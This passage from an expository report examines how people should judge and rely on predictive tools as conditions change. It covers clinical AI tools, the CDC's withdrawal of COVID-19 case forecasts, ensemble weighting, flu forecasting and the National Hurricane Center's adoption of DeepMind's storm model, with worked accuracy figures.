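| Under 65 | 60 | 36 (60%) | 45 (75%) |
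| All | 120 | 86 (72%) | 88 (73%) |

Overall, the tool and the doctor look equally good. If she follows the tool for older patients and her own judgment for younger ones, she is right in 95 of the 120 cases, or 79%.

Only the cases where the doctor and the tool disagreed can show which is better. Suppose they disagreed about 21 of the younger patients, and she was right about 15. If they were equally good, she would do at least that well by luck about 4% of the time. A lead of 8 to 4 would be much weaker evidence, because she would do at least that well by luck about 19% of the time. One doctor could take months to collect 120 cases, so colleagues should pool their records, although this would compare the tool with the average colleague rather than with her.

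To rely on an AI tool appropriately, people need to judge their own accuracy as well as the tool's. In an experiment reported in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who overestimated their own performance gave the same final answer as the AI in 59% of tasks, compared with 69% for those who judged themselves accurately. They were also right less often, in 45% of tasks compared with 61%. Part of this difference in accuracy comes from how the groups were defined, because people who do badly are more likely to have overestimated themselves. But their lower agreement with the AI is consistent with the idea that overconfidence leads people to reject useful advice.

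A record of a tool's accuracy is less reliable when the tool's advice changes the outcome. If a tool predicts that a patient will deteriorate and the staff prevent it, the prediction looks like a false alarm. Scoring works best for tools whose answers someone can check independently, such as software that reads X-rays.

The default should depend on which mistake is worse. For a possible infection, the default might be a second look at every alert. For a score that helps decide who gets an intensive-care bed, it might be a second doctor's opinion. Choosing the default in advance matters because people without feedback tend to continue as before. The default also shouldn't depend on whether the tool agrees with the doctor, since both may be out of date.

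### Displays of recent accuracy

A hospital could do much of the scoring for its staff and show the results beside the tool's advice. This has the best support of the aids researchers have tested, because the speed-dating experiments found that people respond to an observed score. Biswas and colleagues suggest a running count, such as eight of ten answers verified as correct, with separate histories for different kinds of task.

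But the accuracy figure has to come from cases like those the AI now faces. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) warns that an AI's accuracy on one dataset is an unreliable guide to its accuracy on different data. A display that still shows a pre-pandemic average could encourage over-reliance, and even a current figure lags by the time it takes for outcomes to be known. Lu and Yin add that people who focus on one overall score may ignore useful information from their agreement or disagreement with the AI. A good display would therefore give the dates and number of cases, and show results for each type of patient.

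### Warnings about unusual cases

Software that detects when a case is unlike the AI's training data can warn users before the outcome is known. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested a score for how much a case differs from the training data. Online workers saw the score with health predictions based on images, sounds and movement. It significantly changed their answers about whether they would trust the predictions and use them for medical decisions, for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The workers only stated their intentions, so the test does not show whether the score would have led to better decisions.

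Users also need a better way to respond when a warning appears. Lai and colleagues asked 240 online workers to choose keywords marking the comments on which an AI could be trusted to detect abuse. When the AI had been trained on similar comments, using it only on the marked comments worked better than using either the AI or the keywords alone. When it had been trained on different data, this restriction made it more precise, but the keywords alone still did better.

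Lai and colleagues cite *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) as suggesting that a person and an AI together have a better chance of outperforming either one alone when cases are unfamiliar, because the AI is weaker on them.

In a pandemic, warnings might appear for so many patients that staff stop reading them, much as nurses can tire of false sepsis alerts. The warnings would also miss concept drift in patients who look ordinary, as do other monitors that don't use outcome data.

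### Confidence scores

Many tools can show a confidence score with each answer. *The Belief Update Gate* cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which these scores helped people match their trust to the AI's accuracy, but this did not guarantee better decisions.

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, found that people trusted wrong recommendations even when they had information showing that the system was not confident. Four kinds of information about the system all increased trust. Adding details can therefore make a tool more persuasive even when those details should make people more careful.

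Confidence scores are also useful only if the model is well calibrated, and calibration is often the first thing to worsen in a crisis. Showing doctors the original Northwell calculator's probabilities, for example, would have misled them about later patients. Hospitals should check confidence scores against recent outcomes before showing them, and hide them when the two no longer match.

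## COVID-19 case forecasts that the US government stopped publishing

In December 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing forecasts of COVID-19 cases because the actual numbers had repeatedly fallen outside the forecasts' uncertainty ranges. The forecasting teams had revised their forecasts every week and could see within a month how wrong they had been, so slow updates and long waits for outcomes can't explain the failure.

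### How the Forecast Hub worked

University researchers launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect short-term forecasts from many teams in a single format. Over the next 18 months it gathered more than 70 million predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub followed a weekly cycle:

1. Teams submitted new forecasts, typically for each of the next four weeks.
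2. On Tuesday morning, the Hub combined the eligible forecasts into an ensemble.
3. CDC staff reviewed the result.
4. On Thursday morning, the CDC updated its forecasting webpage.

For each place and week, each team gave seven numbers: a median and both ends of its 50%, 80% and 95% prediction intervals. The Hub's ensemble used the median of each number across all the models. If five teams put the top of their 95% interval at 1,100, 1,200, 1,300, 1,500 and 4,000 cases, the ensemble's figure would be 1,300. A single extreme forecast therefore had little effect on the ensemble, whether it was wrong or correctly predicted a surge.

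The CDC first posted ensemble case forecasts in August 2020. County forecasts helped researchers choose sites for vaccine trials, and some people used forecasts to judge their own risk.

### Coverage and the weighted interval score

Prediction interval coverage is the share of intervals that contain the number eventually reported. If a team gives 95% intervals for 50 states and the reported number falls inside 40 of them, its coverage is 80%, so its intervals were too narrow. But a team could get perfect coverage by making its intervals very wide. The weighted interval score (WIS) penalizes both wide intervals and misses, and lower scores are better.

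Take an interval from L to U that should contain the result with probability 1 − α. Its score is

IS = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the interval).

For a forecast with median m and K intervals, and a reported number y,

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × IS over all intervals] / (K + ½).

Suppose two teams both predict 1,000 cases but give different 95% intervals. Using only that interval, their scores are:

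| 95% interval | WIS if 1,000 cases occur | WIS if 1,300 cases occur |
|---|---|---|
| 800 to 1,200 | 7 | 173 |
| 500 to 1,500 | 17 | 117 |

In the worst case, the result is 100 above the first team's interval, so IS = 400 + 40 × 100 = 4,400 and WIS = (150 + 0.025 × 4,400)/1.5 = 173. The narrow interval scores better when the prediction is right but much worse when it is wrong.

The WIS tends to rise with the number of cases, so evaluators often divide it by the score of a simple baseline. The Hub's baseline predicted that last week's count would continue, with an uncertainty range based on past changes. A relative WIS below 1 means a model beat the baseline.

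### The record on 9.7 million forecasts

CDC researchers and their colleagues later scored about 9.7 million case forecasts that 24 teams made between late July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven models beat the flat baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it nationally. For some models, the 95% intervals contained the reported number 23% of the time.

The researchers sorted each state's weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases, using estimates of how many people each infected person went on to infect. Forecasts were generally worst while cases were rising and next worst while they were falling. The share of reported case counts that fell inside the 95% intervals dropped below 50% during the rising phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020 it dropped below 50% even for the ensemble's forecasts of the following week. The last case forecasts that the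 CDC posted, in December 2021, had the worst scores of the period. In most places the reported number fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

A baseline that predicts no change beat many models even when cases were changing fast, because its prediction intervals were wide. This suggests that overconfidence was a large part of those models' problem. The ensemble was less overconfident than most of its members and beat the baseline on average in every phase. In several waves it correctly indicated that cases could rise or fall, but not how quickly.

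Bad data does not seem to be the main explanation. The results were much the same after removing weeks in which states had revised their counts or the counts looked abnormal.

### Why weekly updates were not enough

Each update added recent data to a model, but the forecast reached up to four weeks beyond that data. Suppose cases have been steady at 1,000 a week and then start growing by 50% a week. A forecast made in the last steady week predicts 1,000 cases four weeks later, but the true figure is about 5,100. By then the team has corrected the model to include the 50% weekly growth, and it predicts about 25,600 cases after another four weeks. If the wave has just peaked and cases fall by 20% a week, the true figure is about 2,100, so the updated model's error is larger than the first and in the opposite direction.

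A real model in the Hub, Karlen-pypm, behaved somewhat like this. It used data on circulating variants. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, who included the Hub's leaders, report that it predicted upswings fairly accurately but often greatly overestimated cases near the peak. The same recent trend was followed by different case counts depending on the phase of the wave, which is concept drift in the terms used for hospital tools. The phase could also change before the forecast period ended.

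Teams also lacked an early warning that case trends were about to change. Of the 26 models in the large evaluation, only three assumed that social distancing and similar behavior would change during the forecast period. Reich and colleagues found that signals from digital surveillance modestly improved case forecasts, but mostly when cases were stable, and that the improvements often disappeared when cases rose quickly.

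Recalibration could at least have widened the intervals. In autumn 2021, the Hub's leaders were starting to study adjustments based on the ensemble's past errors, but they worried that the resulting intervals might be too wide to use. An interval from 2,000 to 26,000 cases would have covered both outcomes in the example above, but a hospital could not have planned its staffing around it.

### How the Hub and the CDC cut back

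The Hub and the CDC withdrew the case forecasts gradually:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 6, 2021 | The Hub limits its official case ensemble to one and two weeks ahead |
| September 27, 2021 | The Hub limits it to one week ahead, and limits hospital forecasts to 14 days |
| December 2021 | The CDC stops posting case forecasts |
| February 20, 2023 | The Hub stops producing case ensembles |

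The Hub had no set rule for making these cuts. After looking at the results, Reich and colleagues settled on an informal rule that a forecast was reliable enough to publish if coverage of its 95% intervals never stayed below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. Nearly all the forecasts they suspended had failed this test.

One bad week would have been weak evidence that the forecasts were unreliable. Cases in different states tend to rise together, so misses in 30 states may reflect one surprise rather than 30 separate mistakes. Judging forecasters only on surprising weeks would also make good ones look bad. Long runs of misses in several waves are harder to excuse. But the Hub first cut back its published case forecasts ten months after coverage, the share of actual counts that fell within the prediction intervals, had dropped below 50% in November 2020. A rule written in advance might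 have led to an earlier decision, and nobody could have suspected the Hub of fitting it to the result.

There was also a case for continuing to publish the forecasts, because the ensemble was on average more accurate than the baseline at every horizon, and officials who lost the four-week forecast may have replaced it with a worse guess of their own. But officials most needed a forecast when a wave was starting or ending, which was when the forecasts' stated certainty was most misleading. Cutting the longest horizons first seems a sensible compromise, since it kept the one-week forecasts, which had a better record. The CDC also added a strong disclaimer and used its own changing criteria to decide which forecasts to show each week. The evaluations didn't cover the decisions people made with the forecasts, so they can't show whether the disclaimer made anyone more careful.

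The Hub kept generating the longer forecasts in a separate file for research, much as Michigan's hospital kept computing sepsis scores while its alerts were off. Reich and colleagues said they would probably need to see the longer forecasts succeed during both the rise and the fall of another wave before bringing them back. This standard is demanding, but they had seen three- and four-week forecasts look accurate for months and then fail for weeks.

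### Why death forecasts did better

The Hub did not cut its death forecasts, which came from the same weekly system. By September 2021, the ensemble's record was:

| | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases: coverage of 95% intervals | About 90% | Below 80% |
| Deaths: coverage of 95% intervals | About 90% | 88% |
| Deaths: relative WIS | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Relative to the baseline, death forecasts became more accurate at longer horizons, while case forecasts became less accurate. Deaths were also the only outcome without a sustained period of coverage below 50%.

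The likely reason is that reported cases gave an early signal of deaths. Suppose 1.5% of people with a reported infection die, typically about three weeks later. If a state reports 100,000 cases this week, a forecaster can expect roughly 1,500 deaths in three weeks, because those people are already infected. New treatments and variants change the percentage, but usually more slowly than case numbers change. Forecasts of hospital admissions in France, which also used local case reports, did well too.

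The same delay makes death forecasts less useful for acting early, because by the time cases point to a rise in deaths, the infections have already happened. But officials who had to plan for deaths could reasonably rely on the Hub's four-week death forecasts while ignoring its four-week case forecasts. A single accuracy figure for the Hub would have hidden this difference.

### Weighting models by recent performance

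The Hub's main ensemble treated every team equally, although some teams had much better records than others. The best model in the evaluation, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models, and its developers set the weights by hand each week according to the previous week's performance. It beat the Hub's ensemble on most measures. Giving more weight to models that have done well recently therefore seems promising, but the evaluators could not tell whether the weights, the models or the data had made LNQ-ens1 so accurate. Its developers also stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

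From February 2021, the Hub also ran an ensemble weighted by past performance, but it did not beat the simple one on cases. Reich and colleagues report modest gains from various weighting methods, too small to justify changing the official forecast. Models that did better than the ensemble for several weeks often did much worse afterwards. One probable reason weighting helped so little is that weights based on past errors lag behind the epidemic. A model that assumes continued growth gets the most weight during the rise, so it has the most influence just as cases peak.

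Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, tested methods that change the weights faster. They combined ten models of daily US cases in three waves from 2020 and 2021. Their most successful method, EXP3, comes from research on multi-armed bandits, problems in which a gambler has to learn which slot machine pays best while still playing. It works as follows:

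1. Every model starts with the same weight.
2. For each day in the recent data, the algorithm picks one model at random. A model's chance of being picked, p, equals its weight.
3. It gives that model a reward, r, from 0 if its error that day was the largest of the ten to 1 if it was the smallest.
4. It multiplies the model's weight by e^(ηr/p), then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
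5. To make a forecast, it uses each model's average weight over the period.

The learning rate η controls how fast the weights change. For K models and m days of data, the team set it to

η = √(2 ln K / (K × m)).

With ten models and ten days, η is about 0.21. If the first model picked has the smallest error, its weight jumps from 10% to 49% after one day. With 80 days of data, η is about 0.08 and the weight rises only to 19%. A short window makes the method quick to adapt but sensitive to luck. The team ran the method on 300 slightly altered copies of the data, which reduces some of the effect of luck.

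Dividing by p corrects for how seldom the algorithm picks models with low weights. A gambler needs this correction because she sees the payout only from the machine she plays. Forecasters can see every model's error each day, so Karami and colleagues describe their method as inspired by bandits.

They tested two versions. One averages the models' forecasts using the weights. The other draws one model's forecast at random for each future day, using the weights as probabilities, so its intervals also reflect disagreement between models. Across 12 combinations of wave, data window and horizon, the averages were:

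| Method | WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals | Width of 95% intervals (cases) | Beat equal weights on WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3, random draws | 24,439 | 91% | 204,000 | 6 of 12 |
| EXP3, weighted average | 24,773 | 82% | 132,000 | 9 of 12 |
| Weights from past WIS | 24,915 | 76% | 117,000 | 6 of 12 |
| Equal weights | 25,381 | 76% | 116,000 | – |
| Flat line | 26,450 | 74% | 100,000 | 5 of 12 |

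The best version improved the weighted interval score (WIS) by about 4% compared with weighting the models equally. Its intervals were 76% wider and its central predictions were slightly less accurate, so the gain seems to have come mostly from allowing for more uncertainty rather than from finding better models.

Results also depended on how much data the method had. With ten-day windows, a simple smoothing method that predicts a flat line had the best WIS in five of six settings, and EXP3 had the best in none. With windows of 30 to 80 days, EXP3's weighted average had the best WIS in three of six, because it needed a longer record to distinguish good models from ones that had done well by chance.

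These results are compatible with the Hub's, which also showed modest gains that varied by situation. Karami and colleagues used final case counts, whereas forecasters in 2021 had to work with figures that states later revised. They weighted each model by how well it fitted past data, not by how well it had forecast, and did not compare their ensembles with the Hub's forecasts. An agency could reasonably try adaptive weights alongside an equal-weight ensemble, but there is little reason to think they would have made the case forecasts good enough to keep publishing.

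### Influenza forecasts from 2013 to 2026

The CDC has run a forecasting challenge called FluSight every flu season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when there was little flu. Teams now predict weekly hospital admissions. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten seasons and found that no type of model was consistently best. The CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. Experience may improve forecasts, but less accurate teams may also be more likely to drop out.

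Europe has had similar results. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched a hub called RespiCast in 2023. According to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025), its ensemble beat the baseline and individual models in most of 26 countries over two winters, although its intervals were somewhat too narrow. It did relatively worse in some weeks, probably because of reporting delays, fewer participating teams and the course of the epidemics. Schienle (2026) reports in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* that many models predicted too flat a curve and expected it to turn too early. For severe respiratory infections, for example, they expected a late-January peak, but it came in mid-February.

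CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) ranked the agency's ensemble seventh of 39 models. The ensemble was one of 12 that beat the flat baseline in every jurisdiction. But the forecasts again got worse when flu was changing quickly. National admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending December 27, 2025, and the ensemble's 95% intervals missed both the steep rise in late December and the fall in mid-January.

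A Google model ranked first in the CDC's evaluation of flu hospitalization forecasts. Shamsi (2026) announced the result in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* on the day the CDC published the evaluation. Google's system uses a large language model to write forecasting programs, test them and improve the most promising ones, then combines several of the models. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025–26 the system's forecasts matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus.

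The team made these forecasts in real time, which matters because an earlier success had come from a test on old data. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reported an average WIS of 26 for Google's COVID-19 hospital forecasts for the 2024–25 season, compared with 29 for the Hub's ensemble. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026), Bracher and Funk traced virtually all of this advantage to revised data. Hospitals often report late, especially around Christmas. The Hub's teams had only incomplete figures when they made their forecasts, while Google's program used the corrected ones.

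Google's program and the ensemble scored the same when the latest figure had changed by 1% or less, but Google's program scored 31% better when the figure had changed by more than 25%. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the total difference. The same problem could affect any test on final data, including the test of adaptive weights.

Bracher and Funk accept the later result and note that Google's model ranked first in real time for all three diseases. They add that models' relative performance can change a lot over time. In November 2025, nobody could know which model would come first, but the ensemble had already ranked near the top for ten years. One season in first place is a good reason to include Google's model in the ensemble, as the CDC does, but not yet to replace the ensemble with it.

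### Ordinary seasons and the next pandemic

The current flu season is a harder test because it began unusually early. In mid-November 2026, 11.3% of US flu tests were positive, up from less than 2% in the same week a year earlier, according to Rivers's *Outbreak Outlook* (2026). CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), updated on December 4, predicts between 14,200 and 53,300 admissions for the week ending December 19, a range that runs from about a third of last season's peak to well above it. According to the page, the ensemble forecast may not reliably predict rapid changes, and in most states fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week.

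Even an early flu season is much easier to forecast than a new disease, because forecasters have records of many past winters and many people have some immunity. A season usually has one main rise and one main fall, so even ten years of forecasts include few national turning points. Google's system also did well on RSV, for which it had little data, but RSV is a familiar disease that returns most winters. The system could save weeks of programming at the start of a pandemic, though this would not give forecasters an earlier signal of how people will behave or when a new variant will spread.

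The Hub has already tried applying lessons from flu forecasting to COVID-19. Reich and colleagues say they chose a four-week horizon for COVID-19 cases partly because of their experience with influenza, but fourteen months later they had cut it to one week.

In the next pandemic, an agency could start with one-week case forecasts and forecast further ahead only after these had proved reliable through both a rise and a fall in cases. It could announce in advance how low coverage would have to fall for it to stop publishing a forecast, and score the models during the crisis, as hurricane forecasters do each season. The flu challenges would still be valuable preparation, because they give agencies experienced teams, a shared format and a working scoring system from the first week.

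## Hurricane forecasters and a new AI model, 2025–2026

The US National Hurricane Center in Miami finds out within five days how accurate each of its forecasts was and publishes the errors. In 2025 its forecasters began using a new AI model from Google DeepMind, which soon predicted storms' paths better than any older model. The forecasters had to decide how quickly to rely on it more, whereas most of the tools described so far became less accurate, which gave their users reason to rely on them less.

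### How the Center makes a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, the Center predicts the position of its center (the track) and its maximum sustained wind (the intensity) for eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe the schedule. In Eastern time, a morning forecast works like this:

1. At 8 a.m., forecasters estimate the storm's position and strength, using aircraft, satellite and radar data where they have them.
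2. The 8 a.m. run of the main US weather model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), will not finish until about noon. Software therefore takes the 2 a.m. run and shifts it to match the storm's actual position and strength at 8 a.m.
3. Forecasters compare the available models, including consensus models, which combine several others.
4. At 11 a.m. they publish the official forecast with a written discussion of their reasons.

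HCCA, an important consensus model, gives more weight to models that have performed well and corrects their known biases. The main ensemble of COVID-19 forecasts, by contrast, treated every team equally.

Physics-based models such as the GFS start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations that govern how air, heat and moisture move, which takes hours on a supercomputer. DeepMind's model also starts from the current state, but it predicts what comes next from patterns in past weather, which takes minutes. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), Google trained it on a reconstruction of global weather since 1940 and on records of past storms' tracks and winds. The model still relies on the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based system for the current state of the atmosphere.

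In 2025 the model produced up to 50 slightly different forecasts at a time. The Center's tables list their average as GDMI.

### From testing to everyday use

Google announced the experimental model in June 2025, and the Center's forecasters evaluated it in real time that season. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the Center and its partners tested AI tools before using any for operational decisions. Forecasters then began using them as they gained experience.

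The first prominent test came in August. Local 10 reported in *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) that DeepMind's model had beaten many of the best conventional models, but asked whether this would continue.

In early September, the Center gave an Atlantic disturbance up to a 90% chance of becoming a tropical cyclone. DeepMind's overnight run before Friday, September 5 sharply reversed its earlier prediction that a storm would form. The other models followed by late Friday, and the Center dropped the disturbance from its map on Saturday, according to Local 10's *Forecast Falter* (2025). Anyone who followed DeepMind's new forecast immediately would have been right about a day sooner, but on Friday morning nobody could know whether the reversal was a fluke.

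Later that month, in a discussion of the storm that became Hurricane Imelda, the National Hurricane Center described a track very close to HCCA's, with a little more of DeepMind's forecast blended in by day five. By late October, forecasters were repeatedly naming DeepMind in their discussions.

### The forecasts for Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025 with winds of 160 knots (185 mph), tying the record for the strongest Atlantic landfall. A week earlier, the models had disagreed about where it would go. The Center's discussions show how its forecasts became more aggressive:

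| Discussion | Winds at the time | DeepMind's 50 forecasts | Official peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 23, 5 p.m. | 40 knots | All reach at least Category 3 | 125 knots (Category 4) |
| October 25, 11 a.m. | 60 knots | About 40 reach Category 5 | 135 knots (Category 4) |
| October 25, 11 p.m. | 100 knots | Not mentioned | 140 knots (Category 5) |

On October 23, Melissa was a weak, lopsided tropical storm. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), forecaster Philippe Papin noted that DeepMind's average track had "abruptly shifted" from the northeast side of the models to the southwest side. He moved the official track only slightly south, blending DeepMind with HCCA. He predicted a Category 4 hurricane, close to DeepMind's intensity forecast, although some regional hurricane models predicted an even stronger storm.

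Two days later, in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin described the DeepMind and European AI models as the season's best track guidance so far. But he wrote that he was "not ready to forecast" Category 5, because the track was still uncertain. He forecast winds of up to 135 knots, just below that category.

The official forecast reached Category 5 within 12 hours. In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 19* (2025), forecaster Beven based the timing of the peak on regional hurricane models, which use physics and simulate a storm's core in fine detail, and did not mention DeepMind. On October 26, the center cited both a regional model and DeepMind in support of the same peak, and 48 of DeepMind's 50 forecasts now reached Category 5. The center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 24* (2025) reported that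 Melissa had reached Category 5 by 5 a.m. on October 27, 42 hours after Papin held back.

It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the AI. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) credits the model, under its product name WeatherNext, with predicting a Category 5 landfall with 80% confidence five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead. The Center's discussions suggest that the highest confidence came later, since about 40 of the 50 forecasts showed Category 5 three days before landfall and 48 about two days before. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, credit both improved regional models and AI ensembles with making forecasters confident enough to predict such strong storms.

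According to Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, DeepMind was the best model for Melissa's track, about as good as the official forecast or slightly better. For intensity, the forecasters' official forecast beat every model up to 96 hours ahead, but the 140-knot peak it predicted was 20 knots too low.

### The official results for 2025

The Center measures track error as the distance between the predicted and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.15 ordinary miles each). The figures below are averages for the 2025 Atlantic season, calculated from the same forecasts for every model. They exclude the first two storms, for which DeepMind's model was not available. TVCA is another consensus model.

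| Hours ahead | DeepMind | GFS | HCCA | TVCA | Official | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 26.4 | 46.0 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 31.1 | 170 |
| 48 | 41.4 | 78.9 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 49.2 | 135 |
| 72 | 66.5 | 128.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 81.4 | 103 |
| 96 | 111.7 | 221.3 | 118.4 | 139.6 | 113.9 | 78 |
| 120 | 173.1 | 362.3 | 162.4 | 189.7 | 168.5 | 59 |

DeepMind's three-day forecasts were more accurate than the GFS's two-day forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours, but DeepMind's errors were 15% to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. The official forecast's errors that season were themselves 5% to 14% below their five-year average. At five days, HCCA and the official forecast were both more accurate than DeepMind.

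Before these figures came out, Hogsett said that the official forecast surpasses "any individual model forecast". That was a fair description of earlier seasons, but for Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 it was true only at five days.

For intensity, these were the average errors in knots. IVCN is another consensus model.

| Hours ahead | DeepMind | GFS | HCCA | IVCN | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
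| 24 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| 48 | 12.3 | 20.2 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 13.1 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 25.8 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| 96 | 17.3 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 17.2 |
| 120 | 21.9 | 32.2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 20.4 |

DeepMind and the official forecast were about equally accurate, except that the official forecast was clearly better at 12 hours (an error of 6.1 knots against 7.1) and somewhat better at five days.

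Average errors depend partly on how difficult the season's storms were. The Center therefore also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

At 48 hours, the baseline's track error was 191.0 nautical miles and DeepMind's was 41.4, so DeepMind's skill was 100 × (191.0 − 41.4)/191.0, or 78%. The official forecast scored 74% and the GFS 59%. A score of zero means that a model's error is the same as the baseline's.

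### Good at tracks, useless for intensity

The European Centre's AI model shows why forecasters need to judge a model separately for each task. In 2025, it had smaller track errors than the official forecast across the Atlantic and Pacific, but it had no skill in forecasting intensity.

Local 10 attributes the difference to the training data. The reconstruction of past weather is too coarse to show the small, violent core of a hurricane, and a model trained to minimize its average error on it tends to forecast that storms will weaken too quickly. A storm's track depends mostly on large wind patterns, which coarse data capture well. DeepMind avoided the problem by also training on the recorded winds of past hurricanes.

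The European Centre's physics-based model also has this weakness. Its five-day track forecasts in the Atlantic were nearly as good as DeepMind's, with an average error of 174.5 nautical miles. But its 48-hour intensity error was 24.3 knots, compared with 22.9 for the baseline, a skill of −6%.

DeepMind's accuracy also varied by ocean. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, its track errors were 27% smaller than the official forecast's at four days and 22% smaller at five. But its intensity forecasts there were worse than the official ones at every lead time. At three days, its average intensity error was 12.9 knots, compared with 10.5 for the official forecast. In the Atlantic, DeepMind predicted intensity about as well as the Center did, so a forecaster who judged it by Atlantic storms would have relied on it too much for intensity in the eastern Pacific.

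The accuracy of forecasts of rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, also needs to be tracked separately. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's set of 50 forecasts gave the most accurate probabilities of it two to three days ahead, but performed poorly at shorter lead times. The Center predicted more of the storms that did intensify rapidly than any model did.

### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

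The next season tested the model under different conditions. One of the strongest El Niños on record suppressed Atlantic storms and favored Pacific ones. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named Atlantic storms, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. The eastern Pacific produced 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, three of them Category 5, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026).

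*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures through September 6 from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's model still had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model in the comparison, and it beat the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, while HCCA's were the most accurate.

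The five-day gap was much smaller in 2025, when DeepMind's errors for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific combined were about 6% lower than the official ones. The model may have improved since then, but part of the change probably comes from the larger share of Pacific storms, because DeepMind already had a large lead there.

Isaias formed after those figures. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted that Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. On October 7 the Center moved its forecast track east. *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the 11 a.m. track was still west of both DeepMind's and HCCA's. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on October 9 with winds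 of 105 mph.

The delay could have mattered. The Center issues hurricane watches about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds, so the October 7 track helped determine which stretch of coast got one. But DeepMind was less accurate than the Center on Isaias's strength, so a forecaster who adopted the whole DeepMind forecast because of its track would have given people a less accurate wind forecast.

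### When the record belongs to an earlier version

Conventional models get an update at most once a year, while AI models can change within months or weeks. Google updated the software that tracks storms in DeepMind's forecasts mid-season, in September 2025. The forecasts seemed to improve before Hurricane Melissa, but the published averages for 2025 combine results from before and after the change. In 2026, Google raised the maximum number of forecasts in a set from 50 to 1,000. By September, its public website also showed an experimental system, WeatherNext 3.

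The old version's record is still some evidence about the new one. If both versions use similar data and methods, a model that was excellent last year is unlikely to be poor this year. But an update can improve average accuracy while making forecasts worse for a particular ocean or type of storm, just as updated medical software can miss cancers that the old version found. Forecasters should start with a favorable but less confident opinion of the new version and keep a separate record for it.

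They can also test it on past storms. This is much easier with AI than with physics-based models, because each AI forecast takes minutes. The test has to use storms that were not used to build the new version. If Google trained a version on data that included Melissa, for example, a good forecast of Melissa would show little about how that version would handle the next such storm.

Fixes to a model call for the same caution. In August 2026, the European Centre introduced a correction for its AI model, which had been forecasting hurricanes as too weak. Like recalibration, the correction adjusts only the model's output. In tests on 2025 storms, it cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size. Lowry thinks the corrected model could become a true competitor to DeepMind if the improvement lasts. But the correction applies only to the single forecast, not yet to the sets of forecasts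 that professionals prefer, and he advises staying wary of the intensity predictions in those sets.

The safest test is to run both versions on the same new storms. The small number of storms is a much larger obstacle than computing power, since NOAA estimates that the AI version of its global model needs 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based one.

### What a few storms can establish

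The 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic comparison amount to far fewer than 59 independent tests, because forecasts for the same storm tend to be right or wrong together. The Center issues a forecast every six hours, so a storm that lasts ten days provides about 20 five-day forecasts. Most of the 59 could have come from a few long-lived storms.

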